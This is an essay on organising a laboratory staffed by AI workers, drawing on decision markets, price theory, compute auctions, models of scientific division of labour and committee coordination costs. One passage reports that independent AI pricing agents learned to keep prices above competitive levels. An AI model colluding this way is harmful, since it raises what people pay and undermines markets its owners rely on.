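Even honest and well-informed traders can produce misleading prices. A contract on proteins pays out only if the laboratory chooses proteins, so its price reflects the situations in which that happens. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised this objection to futarchy in 2015, and the blogger Dynomight has made it repeatedly since. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* compares these prices to observational studies, in which people who take a drug may differ from those who don't. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* distinguishes the chance of success given that you observe a choice from the chance of success if you make it.

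Suppose the laboratory is waiting for new protein-design software, which is equally likely to work well or badly. Proteins have a 60% chance of success if the software works well and 20% if it works badly, which makes 40% overall. Soil bacteria have a 45% chance either way. Traders expect the committee to test the software before it decides and to choose proteins only if the software works well, so they will pay $60 for a contract on proteins and $45 for one on soil bacteria. If the committee instead starts on proteins immediately because of these prices, it will be choosing a 40% chance of success over a 45% one.

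Bolton Bailey tested one of Dynomight's examples with real traders. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser reveals which kind coin B is a day before the markets close, then flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice until the reveal, but traders bid coin B's price far above coin A's.

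They had good reason to, because someone who buys a contract on coin B can hardly lose money. If coin B turns out to be the heads coin, its price goes to the top and the contract pays $1. If it is the tails coin, the organiser flips coin A and returns the buyer's money.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in this case but thinks organisers can avoid the bias. It arises when new information arrives after people set prices but before the decision. In Bailey's test, the prices were right again by the time the markets closed. Hanson recommends announcing the time of a decision just before making it and letting people who know what the decision-makers know trade.

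Dynomight has a harder version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close and the same chance that everyone learns the truth about coin B. If B's chance of being the heads coin is h, a contract on it is worth 2h/(1 + h) dollars before anyone knows the truth. If h is 59%, the contract is worth 74 cents, so the organiser would flip coin B if the markets closed that day. The contract is still worth 67 cents when h is 50%, and flipping coin B would then lower the chance of heads by 10 points.

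Hanson's answer is to add waiting as a third option, so that traders bet on coin A, coin B and waiting just before each moment when the organiser might decide. This works in principle, but it spreads the same traders over more markets and requires them to estimate the value of waiting, which depends on every later decision.

His other remedies also have drawbacks for the laboratory. AI workers send in new test results every hour, so the committee would have to ignore any that arrived after the last trade. Letting insiders trade brings their knowledge into the price, but outsiders may stop trading against people who know more than they do. The committee members would also have a financial stake in their own decision.

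### Bets on rejected options

Traders may also have a reason to lie. Suppose proteins are priced at $80 and soil bacteria at $50, and the last trader of the month knows that the true chances are 85% and 80%. If she corrects both prices, the laboratory chooses proteins, and she can expect to make about $210 from her small correction there. If she instead lowers proteins to $79 and raises soil bacteria to $80, the laboratory chooses soil bacteria, the worse line. It cancels her false bet on proteins, and she can expect to make about $4,800 from her bet on soil bacteria.

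*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) also finds that decision markets can give people incentives to misreport and to manipulate the decision. Prediction markets on events that nobody chooses don't have this weakness, because every bet gets settled.

Yiling Chen and colleagues worked out a solution in 2011. The laboratory must sometimes choose at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, and it must divide all profits and losses on the chosen option by the chance it had. If proteins had a 2% chance and are chosen, profits and losses on them are multiplied by 50. On average, each market then pays traders as if its option were certain to be chosen, so the last trader would expect to lose money by lying about proteins. Random choices also remove the bias that new information causes, because they don't depend on protein-design software.

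But the laboratory has to actually follow the random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that the method requires people to choose options they expect to be worse. If the laboratory follows the die 2% of the time, and the die lands on a research line that is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, the chance of success falls by only 0.4 points on average. But when this happens, the laboratory spends three years on a line it thought was a mistake. If the committee would refuse to do that, traders have no reason to trust the rule.

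The bets are also hard to afford. The microbiologist's possible loss of $5,500 would become $275,000 if the soil bacteria option had a 2% chance of selection and was chosen, and the laboratory's maximum loss would also be 50 times as large. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), a paper on small loans, offers a counterpoint to the requirement that every option have a chance of selection, but lending is much simpler than research planning because the lender soon sees whether a borrower repays.

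Random choice works best for small, frequent decisions. When the laboratory picks which of 50 molecules to test next, a wrong pick wastes an afternoon and traders get paid within days. Random choice works much less well for picking a research line, because the laboratory makes that decision rarely and cannot easily reverse it.

### Organisations that use decision markets

A few organisations have let markets decide anyway. Most run on blockchains and issue tokens that trade like shares. MetaDAO, for example, has decided proposals this way since late 2023. For each proposal, people trade one version of the token that counts only if the proposal passes and another that counts only if it fails. If the first is worth enough more than the second, the proposal passes. Using the token's price as the measure of success spares traders from waiting years for an outcome, but it also makes a higher price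 the organisation's aim.

So far, futarchy is a small experiment. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* notes that it has not gained much traction as a practical way to make decisions. Even a long list of past decisions would be hard to learn from, because nobody sees what a rejected proposal would have done.

These markets can also be manipulated. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways in which a proposer can raise the price of the "pass" token without creating matching value for its holders. A proposer who stood to gain a million dollars, for instance, could afford to spend much of it on pushing up the price. The defences require people to review proposals before they reach the market and to judge when to impose penalties. The article concludes that such a system cannot yet be both open to everyone and fully automatic.

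This is less of a problem for the laboratory, because its steering committee would decide which research lines reach the market. The committee could also treat the prices as advice and make the final decision itself. Traders would then have less power over the choice, but they would have to guess what the committee knows and how it will decide, which would bias the prices again.

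## How markets and scientific communities divide work without a central plan

A decision market still ends in a single choice for the whole laboratory, whereas an ordinary economy runs without one. Buyers and sellers decide what to do with their own money and materials, and together they divide up an enormous amount of work that nobody has planned. Scientists do something similar when they pick their own problems. If either method suits AI workers, a laboratory can leave less of the planning to its steering committee.

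### Prices and local knowledge

A planner for a whole economy would need facts that no single person has. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the examples of a shipper who fills the empty holds of passing steamers and a manager who knows of an idle machine. A central office cannot get such facts from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in place and quality.

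Hayek's main example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who can easily switch to another material do so, the price of that material rises, and its users economise too. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, although only a handful know why.

A higher price also shifts the saving to whoever can do it most cheaply. Suppose two factories each use 100 tonnes of tin and together have to save 20. Replacing a tonne costs one factory $1,000 and the other $5,000. If a planner orders each to save 10 tonnes, the total cost is $60,000. If the price of tin rises by $2,000 a tonne instead, only the first factory switches, and saving all 20 tonnes there costs $20,000. A planner who knew both costs could order the same division, but each factory has a reason to exaggerate its own cost.

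Hayek described market competition as planning by many separate people, each of whom knows a small part of the economy well. He also thought that new decisions are needed only because circumstances change, since a planner in an unchanging world could draw up one plan and stick to it. In the antibiotic laboratory, circumstances change every hour as AI workers report new results. A chemist who reads the reports of ten workers knows better than the committee whether they are making progress, but she doesn't know how badly her colleagues need those ten workers, which she could learn from a price.

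### Why firms give orders

Prices can coordinate work without a central plan, yet most people have a boss. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) points out that a workman who changes departments usually does so because somebody ordered him to, not because relative prices changed. Coase describes firms using a phrase from the economist D. H. Robertson, "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation.

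His explanation is that using prices has costs. Buyers have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for every exchange, and they often can't say in advance what they will need. An employment contract avoids much of this by setting limits within which the employer can give orders later.

Giving orders also has costs, and they rise as a firm grows. Managers run out of attention and start putting people and machines to the wrong uses. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market. If hiring a contractor for a toxicity test costs the laboratory $50 in searching and paperwork, while supervising the test in-house takes $20 of a manager's time, the laboratory will run its own tests. If it takes on so many kinds of test that supervising each one costs $60, it should start buying some of them.

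A laboratory with 300 AI workers is like a firm in Coase's sense, because it coordinates work by direction rather than by prices. By his reasoning, central planning suits the laboratory as long as the planners can keep track of what the workers are doing, and the case for prices grows as the tasks become more numerous and varied.

### Auctions of computer time

AI workers run on computers, and organisations have tried to ration computer time by price for more than 50 years. In 1968, the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a PDP-1, a computer that Harvard researchers shared. Users bid for hours in an artificial currency, which was allotted in larger amounts to more important projects. They got their currency back after the hours they had won, so they had no reason to rush at the end of the month. Users learned to bid properly over time, according to *Decentralized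 Markets versus Central Control* (2011).

Students could see from the auction which hours were cheap, but somebody still had to decide whose project was important. The rules of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1970) gave every full-time user 8 "whams" for display terminals and 200 "bams" for processor time, and gave a "panic user" twice as much. Levinthal (1974), in *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources*, proposed dropping currency on another Stanford machine and sorting users into about three priority classes, with the top class small enough that its members could not overload the machine by themselves.

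Interest in pricing soon faded. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues argue that the schemes were too complicated for what they achieved. Most of the machines belonged to a single organisation, and their users cooperated. They also describe problems that any new attempt would face. Few people can say what four hours of processor time are worth to them a week before a conference deadline. Heavy users of an artificial currency run out of it, other users hoard it, and it loses value if every newcomer receives a starting allowance. A community that uses a market must also state openly whom it wants to favour.

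Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, describe a larger trial, which took place at Google in the late 2000s. Engineering teams received budgets and traded long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk space. Each auction had about 100 bidders and worked like this:

1. Google set a starting price for each resource in each data centre, with higher prices where the machines were already busy.
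2. Each team stated which bundles of resources would suit it and the most it would pay.
3. A program added up what the teams wanted at the current prices.
4. Wherever they wanted more than Google had, the program raised the price and added up again.
5. When no resource was short any longer, every winner paid the same price per unit.

Over six auctions, many teams moved to emptier data centres, and some large teams sold their places in crowded ones at a profit. Others paid a large premium to stay, because reworking their software for a new location would have cost more. Only the teams knew those costs, which illustrates Hayek's point about local knowledge. As teams learned to bid, the median gap between a winner's limit and the price it paid fell from 0.9% to 0.1% over the last three auctions. These preliminary results come from Google's own staff, who compared the new prices with the old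 fixed ones but did not test the auction against a careful central planner.

The laboratory could auction its 300 workers in the same way. Suppose each of 30 chemists gets 100 tokens a week. If they all spend everything, a worker costs 10 tokens and each chemist gets 10 workers. In a week when ten chemists are waiting for test results and save their tokens, the other 20 have 2,000 tokens to spend. The price falls to 6.67 tokens and each of the 20 gets 15 workers, without anyone having to ask who is waiting.

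### Economies of AI agents

AI workers could also trade with one another. *Markets and Computation*, an early paper that Drexler co-wrote, proposes that programs charge each other for storage and processor time and pass the cost on to whoever uses the result. If one user owns all the machines and software, the payments return to that user, and the accounting takes up computing power. A single laboratory would therefore benefit from internal prices only if they moved workers to better uses than direct orders would.

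Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect AI agents to lower both of the costs that Coase compared. Markets would become cheaper to use because an agent can compare prices and arrange purchases by itself. Large firms would become easier to run because agents can exchange information almost instantly, while people can pass on only so much of what they know. Managers also have to supervise people because most dislike work, but developers may be able to design agents not to shirk. In one model that Hadfield and Koh discuss, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate in every industry. If the costs inside firms fall faster than the costs of trading, more of the world's work will depend on how well a few planners choose.

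That prediction assumes that agents do what their owners want, and Hadfield and Koh doubt that owners can be sure of this. They also see a threat to Hayek's mechanism. When agents buy on people's behalf, prices still reflect what people want only if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the same model orders supplies for half the laboratories in a country and overrates one manufacturer, that manufacturer's prices will rise even though no chemist prefers its products.

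Automated traders can also distort prices without making mistakes. In repeated pricing games, independent AI agents have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations after 2017. Trading algorithms probably worsened the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. Human markets rely on courts, contracts and identity records, and AI agents so far have no equivalent. A laboratory that let its AI workers buy outside services would need a person to be responsible for what they sign.

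### What prices leave out

In all of these auctions, someone decided beforehand how much money each bidder got. Giving every chemist 100 tokens treats their projects as equally important, and the auction can't determine whether the committee should look for a last-resort hospital drug or a cheap pill.

Prices also undervalue results that nobody pays for. Doctors hold a new last-resort antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, which helps patients but keeps sales low. The American company Achaogen won approval for such a drug in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Since 2022, the health service in England has paid a fixed yearly fee for two antibiotics regardless of how much it uses, but officials had to work out the drugs' value themselves because no market price reflected it.

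Knowledge is hard to sell once it is public. For example, other laboratories will not pay for a published finding that the soil bacteria of a whole region contain nothing useful, even though it could save them a year's work. Scientists publish anyway because they work for credit as well as money, though failed searches earn them little of either.

### Adjusting to one another's results

Hayek made an exception for scientific knowledge. He allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best command of it, though somebody would then have to choose the experts. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was more sceptical of central direction in science. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Giving each helper a separate share of the pieces would achieve little, because few pieces in one share would fit together. The fastest method is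 to let everyone work on the same puzzle in view of the others, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, the rest can look for the next one it makes possible. Polanyi thought that a director who assigned every move would limit the group to what the director could do alone.

In Polanyi's account, each researcher can judge work close to their own, and these areas of competence overlap to cover all of science, so nobody has to understand the whole. He saw markets as another case of the same mutual adjustment, in which people respond to prices instead of published results.

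A jigsaw piece either fits or doesn't, so the helpers never argue about whether they have made progress. The comparison also leaves out the danger that all the helpers may crowd around the most promising corner. The philosopher Philip Kitcher examined that problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Scientists who care only about the truth, and who agree on the evidence, will all choose the approach most likely to succeed, but the community may do better if some of them work on a less likely one.

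Suppose the laboratory has 12 AI workers and two research lines, and exactly one line is viable. The chance is 70% that it is line A and 30% that it is line B. If k workers are on the viable line, they solve it with probability

1 − 0.8^k

so each worker independently has a 20% chance. One worker alone should choose A, which gives a 14% chance of success against 6% for B. All 12 workers reason the same way, but they should not all act on it:

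| Workers on A | Workers on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 65% |
| 11 | 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 2 | 73% |
| 8 | 4 | 76% |
| 6 | 6 | 74% |
| 0 | 12 | 28% |

Each additional worker on a line adds 80% as much as the one before. The first worker on A adds 14 percentage points, but the fifth would add 5.7, less than the 6 that a first worker on B would add. Assigning each worker to the line where it adds the most leads to the best split, 8 on A and 4 on B.

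Kitcher suggested that ambition can push scientists towards such a split. Suppose everyone on the successful line is equally likely to get the credit. With all 12 on A, each scientist has a 5.4% chance of the credit. Someone who moves to B alone has a 6% chance, so one person moves. Nobody follows, because a second person on B would have only a 5.4% chance, while those still on A now have 5.8%. The community ends up with 11 on A and 1 on B, and succeeds 70% of the time. Competition for credit therefore yields a little under half of the possible gain. If solving B brought 1.7 times as much credit as solving A, the scientists would settle at 8 on A and 4 on B.

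The philosophers Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected in 2011 that real scientists don't know how many people are working on each approach or how likely each is to succeed. A planner of AI workers knows exactly how many are on each approach and can assign four of them to B without needing to make them ambitious. Letting each worker pick the approach it thinks best would be a mistake, especially if they are all copies of one model and reach the same conclusion.

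The planner still has to estimate the odds, but splitting the workers limits the harm from a wrong estimate. If the two lines were equally likely, an 8–4 split would succeed 71% of the time, close to the best possible 74%, while putting everyone on A would succeed only 47%.

Whether there is time for a second attempt matters more. Suppose the planner can wait for one round to finish and then reassign all 12 workers, and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Putting everyone on A and then, if that fails, everyone on B succeeds 93% of the time. Keeping the 8 and 4 split for both rounds does no better. Dividing the workers is valuable mainly when there is a deadline or when rivals may succeed first. A planner who reliably changes course after a failure has much less need to divide them.

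### Communities that agree too early

Scientists often do not change course at the right time. In 1954, a large study found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, and most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the idea was right. The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses this case to argue that scientists can share their results too widely.

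In Zollman's 2007 model, each scientist repeatedly chooses between a treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. They always use whichever they currently think is better, and they revise their opinions after seeing their own results and those of their contacts. If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck with the new treatment can convince the whole community to drop it, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer contacts, some scientists don't see the bad results, keep using the new treatment and eventually persuade the others. In the simulations, communities with fewer contacts took longer to agree but were right more often.

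A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose small proteins are the laboratory's best line of research, and each of three pilot studies has a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting otherwise. If all the chemists see all three studies and follow the majority, they abandon proteins about 10% of the time. If they work in three groups that each see only one study, all three groups abandon proteins less than 1% of the time. But there is a 49% chance that at least one group abandons them and wastes its effort until it learns of the others' results.

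In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings. Limited contact helped only when learning was hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and treatments of almost equal quality. In easier cases, well-connected communities were about as accurate and much faster. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested groups of 16 people in 2012 by having them search a hidden map for oil. Contrary to Zollman's result, the well-connected groups found more.

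So a laboratory would be unwise to hide results from its workers in general. The danger in the model is that workers may all abandon a line after bad news, and the committee can guard against this without secrecy by requiring a few workers to stay on a disappointing line for a fixed time, whatever the others report. The danger is greatest if all 300 workers read the same AI-written summary every morning of which line looks best.

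### How well science picks its projects

Polanyi's scientists choose their own problems, but most of them also need a grant, so committees of reviewers strongly influence which problems get studied. The case for science as a planner therefore depends partly on how well those committees choose.

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 researchers to review 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no closer than two scores for different applications. However, the agency had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers saw only good proposals. They might have agreed about bad ones.

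Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared scores with results for more than 130,000 grants that the same agency funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents, even after Li and Agha accounted for the applicants' earlier records. In 2016, Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the data for only the grants with scores in the best fifth and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within that group.

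These findings are compatible if reviewers can separate strong proposals from weaker ones but can't rank the strong ones. In the formula for choosing the best of many ideas, r would then be fairly high for a mixed pile and close to zero for a shortlist, so more meetings about the shortlist would waste time. The Health Research Council of New Zealand accepts this for one type of grant, and since 2013 it has drawn lots among the applications that pass review. For the laboratory's committee, a lottery among its best few lines would also spread the workers out, which is an advantage in Kitcher's example.

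None of these studies can show what the rejected projects would have achieved. They also measure success by citations and patents, which may favour safe work that many others can build on.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) tried to measure that difference in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They looked at whether later works that cite a paper also cite the paper's own sources:

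D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only its sources. A paper that later works cite instead of its sources scores close to 1, and one that extends earlier work scores below zero. As teams grew from one member to 50, their papers fell by about 70 percentiles on this measure. Large teams more often wrote highly cited papers, but those papers tended to develop ideas that were already popular.

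The pattern held across papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, so differences between the people who join large and small teams don't fully explain it. But scientists may form small teams for speculative projects and large ones for projects whose plan is already clear, in which case team size doesn't cause the pattern. The measure is also sensitive to how many sources a paper lists. A laboratory could reasonably keep several small groups on new lines of research and build a large team once one of them works. All the data are about people, so it is unknown whether a group of ten AI workers under one chemist counts as small or large for this purpose.

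### The Equational Theories Project

A recent mathematics project combined an open community with automated workers on a much larger scale. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty contributors answered 22,028,942 small questions in under seven months. Many of the contributors had never met, and some had no graduate training in mathematics.

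The questions concern operations that combine two things into one, as addition does. Such an operation may obey a law, for example that x ∘ y always equals y ∘ x. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for each pair, whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second. The answer was yes for about 37% of the pairs.

Contributors had to write every proof in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check each step. Earlier open collaborations in mathematics, known as Polymath projects, relied on human moderators to review contributions, which would have been impractical with 22 million statements. Because a program checked the proofs, contributors also did not have to trust one another or the software they used. Many of the informal proofs contained serious errors.

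People, software and logic each took part of the work:

- Logic did most of it. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, nobody has to prove that the first implies the third. Of about 8.2 million positive answers, only 10,657 needed a direct proof.
- Automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs by fixed rules, quickly found the positive answers. Computer searches through small examples settled a large share of the negative ones.
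- People invented methods for the cases that resisted the software. Perhaps two dozen of these each needed a construction of their own, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean from several contributors.

Large language models did little of the mathematics. They helped to write the software for displaying results, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rules that settled every question about one law. On the hardest questions, they suggested nothing the participants had not already thought of. These were the public models of 2024 and early 2025, so their performance is weak evidence about newer ones.

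Progress slowed sharply after the first weeks. By mid-October 2024, weeks after the launch, all but 362 answers were known, but finishing those and checking the whole set in Lean took until 14 April 2025. A planner extrapolating from the first month would have expected to finish within days. In a version of the question for finite sets, one case and its mirror image are still open.

The project resembled Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle. Public web pages showed which questions were still open and updated automatically after every accepted proof, so contributors could see where their favourite technique might help. They started their own investigations without asking permission. No one had to assign them to less popular parts of the problem, because their different techniques led them to spread out. The danger Zollman described hardly arose, since a checked proof cannot mislead people the way an unlucky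 experiment can.

The organisers still set the direction of the work. They chose a question that suited crowds and computers, fixed the list of laws, and later added the version for finite sets. They required a single proof language and banned shortcuts that relied on outside software. They also posted the tasks, often at a contributor's suggestion. A contributor claimed a task by commenting on it, and a script prevented anyone else from claiming it at the same time. In an earlier project, the mathematician Terence Tao had recorded such claims by hand. Automating this left the organisers free to review contributions and help people who were stuck. The project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the same system.

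## What it costs a group to coordinate

The Equational Theories Project's software let its contributors work with little discussion, but the members of a steering committee have to inform, persuade and wait for one another. The time and accuracy they lose this way are the group's *coordination cost*. This cost rises as the group grows, while each new member improves the group's judgment less than the one before.

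### Where the losses come from

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 10 pairs for 5 people and 1,225 for 50. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, point out that the time spent communicating depends on whether people speak to everyone at once or to one person at a time. Suppose each of five chemists has a finding that takes ten minutes to explain. If they all meet, the meeting lasts 50 minutes and uses 250 minutes of people's time. If each chemist explains the finding to the other four separately, the 20 two-person conversations use 400 minutes.

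A committee that needs everyone's answer is as slow as its slowest member. If each member replies within a day 90% of the time, a committee of five gets every reply within a day only 59% of the time, and a committee of 12 only 28%. If the committee of five needs only three replies, it gets them within a day 99% of the time.

Talking also gets in the way of thinking. In 1987, the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe put people in separate rooms and asked them to say their ideas aloud. Those who could speak only while nobody else in their group was speaking produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak at any time. This is another reason for committee members to write down their thoughts before they meet.

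The members may also want different things. Suppose two chemists on the committee each want the same 20 workers for a year, which is 1,040 worker-weeks, and each loses ten worker-weeks for every week without a decision. Another week of argument is worthwhile for either chemist if it raises their chance of winning by one percentage point. The laboratory gains from the argument only if the committee learns which project deserves the workers.

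The psychologist Ivan Steiner called what a group loses through the way it works *process loss*. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* states his idea as a formula:

actual productivity ≤ potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is the most a group could achieve with its members' abilities, and it depends on the task. Four people should pull a rope with four times the force of one, but four climbers roped together can go only as fast as the slowest.

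Part of the loss comes from lower effort. Latané, Williams and Harkins tested this in 1979 by asking students to shout as loudly as they could. Groups of six made only 36% as much noise as their members' individual shouts added together. Students who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them made 74% of their usual noise. Lower effort explains 26 of the 64 lost percentage points, and poor coordination explains most of the rest. Committee members can also make less effort, for example by skimming a report that they expect four colleagues to read.

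### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) about why software projects run late. Its best-known claim, *Brooks's law*, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks argued that every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, and that this training can't be divided among several people. He also argued that newcomers add communication links.

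Suppose five programmers have 20 person-weeks of work left, so they will finish in 4 weeks. Their manager adds five newcomers, who need three weeks of training that takes up half of the original team's time. The team completes 7.5 person-weeks of work in those three weeks, and all ten people finish the rest in another 1.25. The project takes 4.25 weeks instead of 4, not counting any time lost as the links between pairs of people increase from 10 to 45. But if 60 person-weeks were left, the newcomers would cut the time from 12 weeks to about 8. Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and it fits projects near their end much better than projects near their start.

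The largest studies measure how much each person produces in teams of different sizes. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, analysed 201 open-source projects on GitHub, with more than 100,000 developers in teams of 2 to 1,711. Comparing teams in which people edited each other's code to a similar extent, they estimate that doubling a team's size reduces output per member by 22 to 30%, so the larger team still produces 40 to 56% more in total. This is evidence that returns diminish, but not that extra people delay a project.

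Other researchers have found the opposite. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that open-source teams produce more per member as they grow, and *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a similar result that weakened in teams of more than ten members. Gote and colleagues suspect that these studies included too many small teams. Among small teams, the larger ones have more contact between members, and more contact is associated with higher output. A study that doesn't account for contact can therefore wrongly attribute the higher output to team size.

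*Oops!... I did it again* (2025) tested the robustness of the 2022 findings by reanalysing ten of the projects with four data-extraction tools. Output per member fell with team size under every tool. But the link between output and contact was positive with three tools and negative with the fourth, so the explanation for the decline is less certain than the decline itself.

Coordination may not be the main reason for the decline. Open-source projects attract many people who contribute once and leave, while a core team can write up to 90% of the code. Occasional contributors lower the average even if they take up none of the core team's time. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the differences in output, so who is on the team and what they are building probably matter more.

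With AI workers, much of the effort Brooks attributed to training new workers disappears, because a planner can send the same written briefing to a hundred of them at once. But a sixth member of the steering committee would still need weeks to learn what the other five know.

### The best size for a group

A planner can weigh the benefit of extra members against the cost of extra links. As the formula for pooled estimates shows, if people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of n estimates has 0.3 + 0.7/n times the squared error of one person's. Suppose a single person's error costs the laboratory 100 points per decision and each link costs 0.5 points. The total loss is then

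100 × (0.3 + 0.7/n) + 0.5 × n(n − 1)/2

If the members report only to a chair and never to one another, there are n − 1 links instead of n(n − 1)/2.

| Members | Cost of errors | Total loss if everyone talks to everyone | Total loss if everyone reports to a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 54.8 | 54.3 |
| 5 | 44.0 | 49.0 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 38.8 | 52.8 | 42.3 |
| 12 | 35.8 | 68.8 | 41.3 |
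| 20 | 33.5 | 128.5 | 43.0 |

The best size is 5 if everyone talks to everyone and 12 if everyone reports to a chair. A group slightly larger or smaller than the best size does almost as well. With six members who all talk to one another, the loss is 49.2, almost the same as with five.

The values used here are invented, and the best group size depends on them. If everyone talks to everyone, the best size is three when the decision matters a tenth as much, and one when it matters a hundredth as much. Cutting the burden of each link to a tenth raises the best size only from 5 to 11, because the number of links grows much faster than the number of members.

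Choosing members who make different mistakes reduces the loss more than making communication easier. If each link adds only a tenth as much to the loss as before, the lowest possible total is 39.1, and 30 points of that come from shared error. If the laboratory instead leaves the links unchanged but finds people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1, six members bring the loss down to 32.5.

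The result for 12 members also assumes that the chair understands every report and combines them fairly. A chair who misreads the toxicologist adds an error that nobody else can catch, because the other members never hear from the toxicologist. The chair also has to handle all 11 links alone.

### One approval or two

The way a group connects its members also determines which mistakes it makes. In the simplest model in Sah and Stiglitz's *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), two reviewers judge whether a project is good or bad, and each can tell the other only yes or no. A project needs approval from both reviewers in a *hierarchy*, but from only one in a *polyarchy*.

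Suppose two reviewers each approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both approvals lets through 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the bad ones. Requiring only one approval lets through 96% of the good projects and 51% of the bad ones.

The antibiotic laboratory might receive 100 proposals from its AI workers, half of them good. Suppose a good proposal gains 10 points. A bad one loses 1 point if it only wastes an hour of computer time, but 20 points if it leads to a failed animal study.

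| Rule | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Net gain, cheap tasks | Net gain, costly tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 385 | 100 |
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% | 316 | 230 |
| Either may approve | 96% | 51% | 455 | −30 |

The laboratory should require approval from only one of the two reviewers for cheap tasks that it can easily undo, and from both for costly tasks. The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether such proposals are worth carrying out on average.

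With more reviewers, the laboratory can reduce both kinds of mistake. If two out of three must approve, 90% of good projects and 22% of bad ones get through, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* likewise concludes that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation with enough layers of reviewers could select projects perfectly as long as each reviewer does better than chance, and only the cost of so many reviews prevents this.

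The best rule also depends on the quality of the proposals. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a committee of a given size should require more approvals when it faces worse projects. A laboratory should therefore require more approvals if its AI workers start submitting many more weak ideas.

When two reviewers must both approve a proposal, reviewing in sequence saves effort but takes longer. The second reviewer reads only the 55 proposals that the first one passed, so the laboratory needs 155 reviews, compared with 200 for a committee whose members both read everything.

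All these figures assume independent mistakes. If both reviewers are copies of one AI model and always reach the same verdict, two approvals provide no more evidence than one. In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, a preprint from the company CataX AI, Wang (2026) adds that the record of a review may not show why two reviewers agreed. They may share a source of error, or one may have copied the other. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer rules out copying.

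### How layers save attention

In 1993 the economist Roy Radner studied how quickly a hierarchy can process information when each manager needs a fixed time to read an item and add it to a running total. If 300 workers each send one report that takes a minute to read, a director working alone needs 300 minutes. Ten managers can read 30 reports each and then combine their totals in pairs in four one-minute rounds, finishing after 34 minutes. Thirty managers need 15 minutes and a hundred need 10. Adding more than a hundred would not speed it up, because the extra time spent combining totals would be at least as long as the reading time saved.

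Radner's model suits facts that people can add up, such as how many molecules passed a test, because adding totals together still gives a correct total. When people summarize judgments about a plan, each layer may reduce accuracy as well as add delay. For example, a summary of summaries may leave out the one sentence about liver damage that should have stopped a project.

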